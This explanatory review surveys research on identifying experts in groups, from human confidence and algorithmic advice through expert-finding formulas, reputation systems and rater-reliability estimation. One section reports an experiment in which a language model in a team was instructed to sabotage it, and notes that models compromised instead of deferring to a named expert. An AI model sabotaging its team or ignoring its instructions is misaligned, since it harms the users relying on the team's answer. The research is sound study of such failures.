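People usually can't observe accuracy, so they look for signs of it. *Does interaction matter?* uses the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of judging how reliable information is by how confidently someone expresses it. The habit is reasonable up to a point, because a higher confidence rating often signals a higher chance of being right, as *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* explains. But the paper also notes that partners' ratings drift towards each other over repeated trials. As they converge, the ratings become less useful for judging which partner is better.

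A system could try to correct for people who are confident about everything. *Does interaction matter?* tests one such correction with an algorithm that chose the more confident partner's answer, using either the raw confidence ratings or ratings adjusted to put both partners on the same scale. Rescaling helped slightly when the weaker partner's sensitivity to the signal was more than about 60% of the stronger partner's. It did slight harm when the gap was larger, presumably because the better partner was generally more confident and rescaling removed that useful evidence. A recommender with access to past answers can do better than either version by checking how often each person is right at each level of confidence.

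Groups can also overlook expertise because of gender. In the bushfire experiment by Melissa Thomas-Hunt and Katherine Phillips, women with the best individual rankings seemed less expert to their groups than women who knew less. These groups failed to recognise their expert, whereas Mahmoodi's pairs could see who was better but did not act on it. Naming the expert should therefore help the bushfire groups more, provided that the recommender chooses by correct answers, since one that learned from members' opinions would repeat their mistake. The experiment does not show whether a group would have listened to the woman once it knew her score, or looked for reasons to doubt it.

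Formal power is a harder case, because a system that identifies the expert doesn't change who gets to decide. In *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, Coll, Bain and colleagues (2024) gave decision power to the worst performer in some groups. This noticeably harmed the groups only when they had first received feedback on everyone's performance. A follow-up study confirmed that accurate feedback made people better at identifying expertise, so knowing more about who was expert apparently hurt these groups. In two further studies, people who knew that power didn't match performance thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success.

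This is a risk for workplace recommenders. Suppose the assistant tells the whole database team that B is the expert while A, as team lead, keeps the final say. If A then overrules B, the others may put less effort into a plan they think came from the wrong person. The experiment was more extreme because it gave power to the worst member, and most managers are presumably not the worst judge on their team. Even so, an organisation that publishes expertise scores should decide beforehand whether the highest scorers will also get more say.

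### When an algorithm rates a person

In all the studies described so far, people learned about one another from test results, the experimenters or conversation. In a few others, an algorithm supplied the information, but it rated people's honesty or cooperation rather than their expertise.

In *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019) used a money game in which one player can send up to 10 units to another. The receiver gets three times that amount and chooses how much to return. Thirty people in five groups of six played repeatedly with changing partners. Depending on the version of the game, they saw nothing about their partner, a fixed alias such as "Mr. Black", a trust score between 0 and 1, or both the alias and the score. The score started at 0.5 for everyone, and software calculated it from the partner's past behaviour.

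Senders gave nothing in 33.3% of rounds when they had no information about their partners, compared with 9.3% when they saw aliases, 13.6% when they saw scores and 12.7% when they saw both. On average, they gave about as much with a score as with an alias, and showing both did not increase the amount. A partner's score predicted the amount sent only when senders could see it, so they were evidently using it. An alias lets people recall how someone has treated them before, and the score seems to have substituted for that memory.

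That is encouraging for a recommender in a new or very large team, whose members have no shared history to remember. But the score measured how generously someone had played, and a generous colleague can still give wrong technical advice. The players also never received a false score, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed one. Part of the improvement may have come from players being more generous because they could expect their next partner to see their score (a later section covers how people respond to being scored).

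People also appear willing to let an algorithm judge whether someone is trustworthy. In *Can Algorithms Help Us Decide Who to Trust?*, De Cremer, McGuire and colleagues (2019) told 136 participants in an online simulation that they would work with a partner, and gave them a score for that partner's trustworthiness. The score supposedly came from either an algorithm or a 15-minute conversation between the study's leader and the partner. Participants credited humans with better social skills, but 61% said they would prefer the algorithm's assessment. This is evidence of what people find acceptable, but it doesn't show how they would treat a partner with a bad score, or react if a colleague they already trusted received one.

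### Asking for advice and receiving it unasked

Lie detection is a stricter test, because following the algorithm can mean accusing somebody. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Each of 2,040 judges then read one statement and decided whether it was true. Judges earned £0.50 for a correct decision and knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. They also knew that half of the statements were lies, but judges without help called only 19% of the statements lies. These judges were right 46.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the researchers' algorithm was right 66.9% of the time.

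One group of judges always saw the algorithm's verdict. When it was "true", 87% agreed, but when it was "false", only 40% did. Another group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% did. Of the buyers, 94% followed a verdict of "true" and 85% followed a verdict of "false".

Judges who wanted the advice followed it, and most of the others seem to have ignored it. A rough calculation supports this. Among buyers, a verdict of "false" instead of "true" raised the accusation rate by 79 percentage points. If 31% of the group that always saw the verdict had responded like buyers and the rest had ignored it, the verdict would have moved that group's accusation rate by about 25 points. The actual difference was 27. It isn't clear that buyers were more inclined to accuse to begin with. In a third group, judges who asked for the verdict but didn't receive it accused writers 28% of the time, against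 21% for judges who hadn't asked, a difference small enough to be chance.

A manager who asks Copilot who knows most about databases is like the buyers, while an employee who sees a skill tag on a colleague's profile is more like the judges who got the verdict without asking for it. If the pattern carries over, the manager will usually follow the assistant's suggestion, so a wrong answer to the manager will do more damage than a wrong tag on a profile. Von Schenk and colleagues note that the small price may have exaggerated the difference, since people who have paid for advice may feel committed to using it, and they suggest testing a free version.

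Showing everybody the verdict still improved overall accuracy more. Judges who always saw it were right 56.5% of the time, against 50.8% in the group that had to buy it, because most people in that group never did. Both groups would have done much better by following the algorithm every time. The judges were reluctant to accuse, and teams may be similarly reluctant to follow a recommender. Acting on even a positive recommendation, such as "B is an expert", means overruling A when A and B disagree.

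Timing has a large effect too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants talk briefly and then each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, that person takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Almost all contestants indicate that they will split, but 46% steal. Viewers predicted 53.5% of the choices correctly, while a model trained on facial expressions, speech, age and other features predicted 65.6%.

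In the main experiment, 597 people each watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. Some saw a flag on four of the clips, indicating that an algorithm had rated the contestant very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three out of four flags were correct, though participants didn't know this. The table gives the average estimates for clips with each kind of flag, and for the same clips when participants saw no flags.

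| When people saw the flag | "Very unlikely to steal" | "Very likely to steal" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.4% | 43.7% | 6.3 points |
| After the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 16.2 points |
| Before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 38.0 points |

Accuracy improved most on the contestants the algorithm classed as likely to steal. People got 40.7% of these right without a flag, 46.9% with a flag after the clip and 60.9% with a flag before it. The flag contained the same information either way, so a perfectly rational viewer would have given it the same weight. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people who see the flag first look for evidence that supports it, whereas people who have already formed an opinion judge the flag against it. Participants who saw the flag after the clip mostly reported relying on their own beliefs.

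Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies of algorithmic advice. The advice influenced people in all nine studies where they saw it before making up their minds, but had little or no effect in the four where they saw it afterwards. The studies covered subjects from medical scans to restaurant inspections, so other differences between them may explain part of the difference in results. But the pattern agrees with what Hertz and colleagues found about private decisions in an experiment without an algorithm.

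A team that wants its members to follow a recommender should therefore consult it before the discussion starts, but only if the recommender is usually right. If it named the wrong person at the start, people would look for reasons to believe that person, and they would be less likely to correct the mistake than if they had heard the name at the end. When the system's accuracy is unknown, it seems safer to let people write down their own views first, even though they will then make less use of the advice.

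No published experiment seems to have had an AI system tell a live human group which of its members to follow. Researchers have given groups algorithmic advice about the decision itself and have added AI members to human teams, but neither shows what happens when a system singles out one person in front of the others. A useful experiment would compare correct and incorrect recommendations, because a group that always obeys would appear to do well if the system were always right. It would also need to include groups that decide by majority vote, and to vary whether the whole group or only the person in charge sees the name.

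### Teams of language models

Pappu and colleagues ran a version of that experiment on AI systems. They put four language models in a team, let them discuss a problem for four rounds and took a majority vote of their final answers. In some runs they told the team which member was the expert, which let them distinguish failing to identify the expert from failing to use the expert's knowledge.

Three of the tasks came from research on human groups: the Moon exercise, a similar exercise about a yacht fire, and a problem in which the team ranks four candidates for student president. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both much weaker than current models. The researchers made one of them the expert by giving it the relevant information.

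The teams made far larger errors than their expert did alone, and naming the expert hardly helped, even though the models' prompts included firm instructions to defer. On the Moon task, the team's error was 79% larger than the expert's without the name and 82% larger with it. On the yacht task, the figures were 56% and 59%. On the student election task, the gap fell from 99% to 74%, but the estimates are uncertain enough that this could be chance.

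Pappu and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to classify what the members did in conversation. Two people checked a sample of 50 conversations and agreed with the model 94% of the time. In one exchange about the Moon task, the expert declined to rank a portable heater higher, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature and that the team would be on the light side of the Moon. Another member acknowledged these points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth as a compromise.

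Such compromises were associated with larger errors, with correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student election. Teams did better when non-experts deferred to the expert and worse when the expert made concessions to them. The yacht task showed the same tendencies, but too weakly to rule out chance. Teams of eight also performed worse relative to their expert than teams of two or four. If every member pulls the answer towards their own view, each additional non-expert reduces the expert's influence on it.

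The results look better on standard AI test questions, where the researchers used stronger models. They drew the teams from Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 3, 3.5 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini and o4-mini. Here the expert could change with every question. The researchers usually named as the expert a model that had answered the question correctly on its own, but they didn't tell the team that its answer was correct. The last column of the table shows the score a team would get if it always picked the best model for each question.

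| Test (100 questions each) | Team not told | Team told | Best single model | Best model for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

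On four of the five tests, naming the expert raised the team's score by 7 to 12 points and took it past the best single model. The abstract gives losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but that figure is for teams that weren't told. Teams that were told fell short of the last column by about 24% on Humanity's Last Exam and by 4% to 6.5% on the other tests. The models therefore made considerable but not full use of a correct recommendation. This is a best case, because a real recommender wouldn't know in advance who had the right answer to each question.

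The habit of compromising may help protect a group from sabotage. In a separate test on the Moon and yacht tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and instructed it to sabotage the team. The final rankings got only slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to discussion diluting extreme opinions, whether they come from an expert or a saboteur. Suppose three members rank an item fourth and one ranks it twelfth. A plain average puts it sixth, so the group loses most of what the dissenting member knows if that member is the expert, but avoids most of the damage if it is the saboteur.

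Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages this behaviour, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked such training. The saboteur test included no expert, so it doesn't measure how much protection a team would lose by learning to defer. It also doesn't cover what happens when a system recommends the wrong member, because nobody introduced the saboteur to the team as its expert.

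## Estimating expertise from documents and links between people

In most of these experiments the researchers knew who the expert was, because they had the right answers or had given one person extra information. A company or a forum rarely has that advantage. It does have a lot of text and records of who helped whom, and most expertise recommenders work from one or both. (A later section covers scoring people by how often they agree with one another.)

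### Searching what people have written

Early company directories asked employees to rate their own skills against a list of keywords. In *A language modeling framework for expert finding*, Balog, Azzopardi and de Rijke (2008) explain that this was tedious, so few people kept their profiles up to date. They describe two methods that use documents instead. Both count words to estimate how likely a person would be to write the words in the search query, so they are far simpler than the language models behind today's chatbots.

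The *candidate model* pools all the documents connected with a person into one profile and compares the query with that:

P(query | person) = ∏ₜ [(1 − λ) × Σ_d P(t | d) P(d | person) + λ P(t)]

Here P(t | d) is the share of document d's words that are the word t, and P(d | person) is the document's weight as evidence about the person. P(t) is the word's share of all the text in the collection. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of P(t) is mixed in, so that one missing word doesn't reduce a person's score to zero. The symbol ∏ₜ multiplies the results for all the words in the query.

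The *document model* compares the query with each document separately, then adds up the results for the documents connected with each person:

P(query | person) = Σ_d P(d | person) × ∏ₜ [(1 − λ) P(t | d) + λ P(t)]

Suppose the manager searches for "database upgrade", and the two engineers have written three short notes.

| Author | Note | "database" | "upgrade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Database backups, database storage | 2 of 4 words | 0 |
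| A | Laptop upgrade, phone upgrade | 0 | 2 of 4 words |
| B | Overnight recovery, failed database upgrade | 1 of 5 words | 1 of 5 words |

Each query word makes up 3 of the 13 words overall, a share of 0.231. Let λ be 0.5, and let each of A's notes count for half.

In the candidate model, each query word makes up 25% of A's profile and 20% of B's. A scores (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.231)² = 0.058 and B scores (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.231)² = 0.046, so the model ranks A above B even though A has never written about a database upgrade.

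In the document model, each of A's notes contains one of the words but not the other, so each scores (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.231) × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.231) = 0.042, and A's average is also 0.042. B still scores 0.046 and now ranks above A, because B's note contains both words.

Balog and colleagues tested the models on 331,037 pages from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. They scored each search 1 if the highest-ranked correct expert came first in the results, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On the 2005 test questions, the document model averaged 0.61 and the candidate model 0.47. On the 2006 questions, the document model averaged 0.94 and the candidate model 0.73.

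A system could score highly on the 2005 test by working out who belonged to which group, because the questions were the names of the Consortium's working groups and the "experts" were their members. People judged the 2006 answers by hand, which is better, but neither test checked whether the listed experts were right about anything. Balog and colleagues acknowledge that their models contain no specific knowledge of what an expert is. The same formulas could find places or events connected with a topic.

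The formulas also give higher scores to people who are mentioned in many documents. In the simplest version that Balog and colleagues tested, every document that mentions a person gets the same full weight, however many others mention them. In the document model, A's two notes then total 0.084, compared with 0.046 for B. In a large collection, even a note about the office party would add slightly to A's total, because the background term is never zero. An engineer who fixes databases but explains the fixes only in conversation gets no increase in score for that work.

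A person's status can affect the estimate. To calculate how likely someone is to be an expert, the system multiplies the probability that they would write these words by a starting probability for that person. Balog and colleagues use the same starting probability for everybody but mention that a company could raise it for senior staff. This would be prestige bias if seniority were a weaker sign of expertise than the company assumed.

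Later systems match meanings as well as words. *Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) trains a small neural network that represents words and people as lists of numbers, giving similar lists to related words and people. It could connect B with "database upgrade" even if B had only written about "migrating Postgres" (a database program). But the network still learns about people from documents connected with them, so it can't identify an expert who has none.

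### What a current product reads

Microsoft's People Skills, the service in the opening example, uses data from meetings as well as emails and documents, so it might count B's spoken explanation if B gave it in a meeting the service can access.

Employees can correct the tags that colleagues see, which helps with obvious mistakes, such as a "React" tag on someone who only wrote the project's budget. But this brings back some weaknesses of the old directories, since it depends on people judging themselves accurately and bothering to make corrections. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how often an individual tag is right. Testing employees on the tagged skills would give a useful figure, because a count of rejected tags would miss the wrong ones that people were happy to keep.

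### Ranking people by whom they help

A forum also records who answers whom. If Ben answers a question from Ada, that is some evidence that Ben knows more than Ada about the subject. If Cleo then answers a question from Ben, she probably knows more still. Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic (2007) turned this idea into a score in *Expertise Networks in Online Communities*. They adapted PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. A person's score is

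ER(person) = (1 − d) + d × [ER(U₁)/C(U₁) + … + ER(Uₙ)/C(Uₙ)]

where U₁ to Uₙ are the people they have helped, and C(U) is the number of people who have helped U. If three people helped Ada, each gets a third of the credit. Zhang and colleagues set d to 0.85, so everyone gets 0.15 points for free.

Suppose Ben has answered questions from Ada and Eli, Cleo has answered one from Ben, and nobody else has answered anything. Everyone starts with 1 point, and each round uses the scores from the round before.

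| | People helped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Eli | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 2 | 1.85 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 0.49 |

The scores stop changing after three rounds. Ben helped the most people, but Cleo ranks first because she helped someone who could help others.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Java programming forum with 13,739 users and 333,314 messages. Two independent Java experts read the posts of 135 randomly chosen users who had posted at least ten times, and rated each user on a five-point scale from "newbie" to "top Java expert". The experts mostly agreed (correlation 0.83). Zhang and colleagues dropped one user with too little evidence and ten whose two ratings differed by more than one level, then compared the remaining ratings with several automatic scores.

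All the scores tracked the ratings fairly well, but the PageRank-style one did no better than simpler ones. Slightly better than the rest was a formula that uses only the number of answers a and questions q that a person has posted:

z = (a − q) / √(a + q)

Someone with 100 answers and no questions scores 10, while someone with 60 answers and 40 questions scores 2.

The likely reason is that the top experts on this forum answered everybody, including complete beginners, so helping a beginner didn't suggest that someone was only slightly better than one. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they simulated a forum where experts answer everybody. When they simulated one where people mainly answer those just below their own level, the PageRank-style score was among the best. An office may be more like the second forum, since senior engineers have little time for beginners' questions,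 but someone would have to check this before choosing the more complicated formula.

The human ratings are also limited because the two experts judged users by their posts. The test shows that links can stand in for a careful reading of what people wrote in public, but it did not cover Java programmers who never visited the forum, however skilled they were. Scores based on links favor people who are already visible to those who need help, and scores based on documents favor people who write things down. An expert who is shy or works the night shift may score low on both.

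### Mutual endorsement and fake accounts

People can also create links just to raise their scores. Under the formula above, two friends who answer only each other's questions each get 1 point, about twice Cleo's score. One person can also open ten accounts, ask a question from each and answer all ten from a main account. Each fake account passes on 0.85 × 0.15 points, so the main account reaches 1.43, nearly three times Cleo's score. Researchers call this use of fake accounts a Sybil attack.

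The best-known defence comes from file sharing, where people download files from strangers and some are fakes. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), each member i counts their good downloads from member j and subtracts the bad ones. Negative totals become zero, and i then divides each total by their sum to get shares cᵢⱼ that add up to 1. This stops anyone from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings.

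The system then repeatedly updates every member's overall trust t:

new tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ

The part in brackets gives more weight to ratings from trusted members. The last term gives a fixed share of trust, a, to *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's founders. For everyone else, p is zero. The forum formula gave the free points to everyone, including fake accounts.

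Take a network of four accounts. Pat is pre-trusted and gives all her trust to Gail. Gail gives 90% of hers to Pat and 10% to a fake account that has fooled her. That account and another fake one give all their trust to each other. If everyone starts with 25%, the two fakes together hold the following share of all trust:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
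| No pre-trusted members (a = 0) | 50% | 52.5% | 55% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Pat pre-trusted (a = 0.2) | 50% | 42% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 15.1% |

Pat's special position means that a fifth of all trust returns to Pat in every round. Without it, the trust that passes to the fakes through Gail's mistake would never come back. That mistake accounts for all of the 15% that the fakes still keep.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues where 40% of members were malicious and vouched for one another, EigenTrust cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10%. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes. The attackers did better when they divided the work. Some supplied only genuine files, earned trust, and used it to endorse the others, who supplied only fakes. To cause the same number of fake downloads, they needed less than half as many genuine files as when every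 attacker supplied a mix of genuine and fake files. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also identify an attack by two cooperating kinds of member as the one that EigenTrust handles poorly.

The attack works because EigenTrust treats people who supply good files as honest raters. An expertise recommender that copied the method would have to treat people who give good answers as good judges of other people's answers. That assumption is plausible for an expert rating others in the same subject, but an excellent database engineer could still endorse a friend who knows nothing.

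Traupman reports a proof that any system that treats all accounts alike is vulnerable to fake accounts, which suggests that a better formula alone can't replace pre-trusted members. An attacker can build a complete copy of the network out of fakes, with the same pattern of ratings. A formula that uses only this pattern gives the fake in the top expert's position the same score as the top expert. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* reports that some rules that treat accounts differently resist such attacks, but somebody has to decide which accounts get the special treatment.

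If a company used pre-trusted members to guard against fakes, senior staff would be the obvious choice. Scores would then depend on status again, because the opinions of senior staff would shape everyone's score, and a specialist whom no one in their circle had rated would get a score of zero.

### What the defences cost newcomers

A new member of an EigenTrust network starts with zero trust, as a fake account does. If people always chose the most trusted supplier, newcomers would never get a chance to earn trust, and whoever gained an early lead would end up with nearly all the requests (a later section covers this effect). Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose suppliers at random, with a 10% chance of picking a member with zero trust and otherwise in proportion to trust.

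An attacker can use fake accounts to take most of this reserve. If ten honest newcomers can all supply a file, each has a 1% chance of being chosen. If an attacker adds 990 fake accounts that also offer it, each newcomer's chance falls to 0.01%. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to create, for example by asking people to read distorted text from an image. That was sensible in 2003, but AI models can now read such text. Charging money or checking identity documents would work better, but would also put off some honest people.

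Friedman and Resnick (1999) argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that when people can easily change their names, newcomers have to put up with some poor treatment until they have built a reputation. If a community treats strangers well, anyone with a bad reputation can return as a stranger. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a model where players meet at random and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation than one that makes newcomers earn good treatment.

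Companies largely avoid the problem of fake accounts because they know who their employees are. A workplace recommender therefore has no need to give newcomers low scores until they build a record, but it may do so anyway because a new hire has written few documents and helped few colleagues. The company could fix this by using other evidence, such as a skills test or previous work, or by showing "not enough information" instead of a low score.

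### How the order of a list changes whom people choose

These details matter more if people act on the ranking, and an experiment on choosing teammates suggests they do. In *Augmenting Team Diversity and Performance by Enabling Agency and Fairness Criteria*, Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues (2024) gave 83 teams of four people 20 minutes each to design a campaign to recruit volunteer drivers for cancer patients. Software formed some teams at random and others to be as diverse as possible in age, gender, race and skills. In the other two conditions, people searched for teammates themselves and invited them from a ranked list.

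One version of the list ranked candidates by how well they fitted the search. The other multiplied this fit by a score for how much each candidate would add to the team's diversity. Participants didn't know how the system ranked candidates.

By the paper's estimates, moving a candidate down the list by one standard deviation cut the odds of an invitation by about 70%. A candidate's diversity score had no detectable effect on invitations with the ordinary list, but with the re-ranked list, a score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled the odds, even after allowing for position.

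The finished teams changed much less than the invitations. Teams from the re-ranked list were slightly more diverse in age, gender and race than those from the ordinary list, but the difference could be due to chance. An invitation adds a member only if the other person accepts and the team has room.

Student judges nevertheless rated the campaigns by teams from the re-ranked list as significantly more original than those by teams from the ordinary list. Gomez-Zara and colleagues credit the combination of free choice and diversity. The small difference in diversity makes that explanation doubtful, and the paper reports no significant advantage over teams assigned at random. The researchers also assigned conditions to whole sessions, of which there were only 13, so one unusually good group of people could have affected the result. The evidence that rankings change whom people *approach* is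 much stronger, because it comes from 4,383 individual recommendations.

Small differences in an expertise recommender's scores can have large effects. If A scores 0.058 and B scores 0.046, a manager sees A's name above B's and may never contact B. But a ranking can help people whom others would overlook. Gomez-Zara and colleagues cite a field study by Twyman and colleagues in which people without previous collaborations benefited particularly from appearing among a searcher's top ten recommendations.

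## Estimating reliability from agreement when the answers are unknown

Documents and links can suggest who knows about a subject, but a platform that pays people to judge AI-written answers needs to know how often each person is right. It usually has no correct judgments to check against, which is why it pays people, but it does have several people's judgments of the same items.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rate when the correct answers are unknown. It deals with patient records, where the true response is often unavailable. The method starts with a guess at the answers and uses it to estimate how accurate each person is. It then re-estimates the answers with a vote weighted by those accuracies, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

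### Guessing the answers and scoring the people

Let eⱼ(k, l) be the probability that person j gives the label l when the true answer is k, and let π(k) be the share of items whose true answer is k. Given these numbers, the probability that an item's true answer is k is proportional to

π(k) × e₁(k, l₁) × e₂(k, l₂) × …

where l₁, l₂ and so on are the labels that people gave the item. Given those probabilities, the method re-estimates each person's error rates:

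eⱼ(k, l) = [sum of P(k) over the items that j labelled l] / [sum of P(k) over all the items that j labelled]

Here P(k) is the current probability that the item's true answer is k, and the new π(k) is the average of P(k) over all items. Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximization, or EM.

Keeping a separate error rate for each true answer helps account for people who favor one answer. Someone who labels everything "correct" is right about every correct item but gets no weight, like the guru's followers in the earlier example.

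The example below uses a simpler version, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls the one-coin model. Each person has a single accuracy, whatever the true answer is. Ines, Jon and Kim each judge whether ten AI-written answers about databases are correct. Beforehand, each answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect.

| How they voted | Number of answers |
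|---|---|
| All three agree | 5 |
| Ines disagrees with the other two | 1 |
| Jon disagrees with the other two | 2 |
| Kim disagrees with the other two | 2 |

The first guess at a judgment's probability of being right is its share of the votes, which is 67% for a two-to-one majority. Ines's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the judgments she gave: (5 × 1 + 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80. Jon and Kim get 0.77 each.

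The method then revises the answers by multiplying odds, as in the weighted vote described earlier. Ines's odds of being right are 4 to 1, and Jon's and Kim's are 3.29 to 1. When Jon or Kim is outvoted, their odds cancel out, and the majority has an 80% chance of being right. When Ines is outvoted, her odds of being right fall to 4 / (3.29 × 3.29) = 0.37 to 1, or a 27% chance. A second round raises her estimated accuracy to 0.84, because the answers on which she was in the majority now look more likely to be right.

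| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 7 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's accuracy | – | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Jon's and Kim's accuracy | – | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Chance that Ines is right when outvoted | 33% | 27% | 33% | 51% | 72% |

In the seventh round, the method overturns the majority's answer on the one question where Ines alone disagreed. This fits Dawid and Skene's description of the EM algorithm as "slow but sure".

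However, ten items are far too few to rely on. If Ines instead of Kim had been outvoted on one item, the estimates would be 0.95 for Kim and 0.72 for Ines. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that small samples can also produce estimates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software makes these estimates less extreme by starting from a weak assumption that people are right 60% of the time, given the weight of about eight ratings.

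An assumption of this kind is necessary for another reason. If all ten answers were reversed, and Ines were right 5% of the time and Jon and Kim each 28%, the same votes would be exactly as probable as before. We can't tell from the votes which version is true, so the method has to assume that most people are right more often than not.

### When agreement tracks accuracy

That assumption often holds. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, studied an even simpler score, a person's average percentage agreement with everyone else. If N people judge yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, the expected gap between two people's scores is

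(difference in their accuracy) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p − 1)

where p is the average accuracy of all the others. With ten people and p = 0.7, someone who is right 90% of the time should score about 11 points higher than someone who is right 60% of the time. As with the novice who rates experts by agreement, the gap disappears at p = 0.5 and reverses below it.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the score on four sets of human judgments whose correct answers later became known. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, and 0.84 for both 90 forecasters of world events and 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. The best performers made similar judgments, while poor performers were wrong in many different ways. People chosen for high agreement on some cases did better than average on other cases. But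 on cases where the majority was wrong, people with higher agreement were not more accurate.

Paid crowdworkers are a harder test of these methods. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) compared four estimates of workers' reliability with the workers' actual accuracy on questions with known answers. Most workers got about two-thirds of these questions right. The EM method overestimated their accuracy but came closest to matching how much it varied between workers.

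These scores can also underrate a person who receives difficult items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD that sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^−αβ), where α is the person's ability and β is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.2. GLAD estimates both α and β from the same votes, so it needs more data than a model that estimates only one accuracy per person.

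### When most evaluators share a mistake

Suppose Jon and Kim learned about databases from the same outdated manual. They judge six of ten answers correctly and make the same mistake on the other four. Ines judges all ten correctly.

The votes alone show that Jon and Kim always agree and that Ines disagrees with them four times. The Dawid and Skene method starts by estimating Jon's and Kim's accuracy at 0.87 and Ines's at 0.73. The gap then widens with each round because every disputed answer counts as further evidence against Ines.

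| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Jon | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Kim | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The estimates would stay the same even if the pattern continued for 10,000 answers. If Jon and Kim were always right and Ines were right 60% of the time, the votes would be identical to these, so no method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two situations. The evaluators' average accuracy is 73%, which is above one half, but the formula for agreement also assumed independent errors. Kurvers and colleagues accept that the link between agreement and accuracy can fail when some people's errors are more closely related than others'.

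A system can look for groups whose members agree suspiciously often and reduce the weight of their votes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) does this for AI agents, which tend to make the same errors when they share an underlying model. But if the platform counted Jon and Kim as one voter, the vote on each of the four disputed answers would be tied one to one, which still wouldn't show that Ines is right. Two excellent judges who had never met would also agree very often, and the platform would lose information by discounting them.

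### Questions with known answers

The platform can get outside evidence by mixing in questions it can already answer, often called gold questions. In Ines's case, suppose it learns the true answers to two of the four disputed items and holds them fixed while the Dawid and Skene method runs. The estimates then move towards 1.0 for Ines and 0.6 for the others, and the method also gets the other two disputed answers right. Learning only one of the four doesn't reverse the result.

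If the two known answers came from the six items on which everybody agreed, the estimates would still end up backwards. The known questions therefore have to include the kind of item that people get wrong, and these are hard to find. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) advises choosing questions that have certain answers but otherwise resemble the rest of the work, and questions on which a whole profession is mistaken seldom look certain. The person who writes the answer key may also have read the same manual as Jon and Kim, and so may make the same mistakes.

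The same paper suggests using between a few tens and a hundred known questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from work on numerical estimates, in which the number of known questions is the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would then answer 20 known ones. If these are yes-or-no questions, luck can still distort the result of such a short test. Reusing the same few questions saves money, but workers can recognise them and warn one another.

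Known answers matter even more when each item has only two labels, because a disagreement doesn't show which labeller is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 items labelled by people to set the starting values before combining the labels of two AI classifiers.

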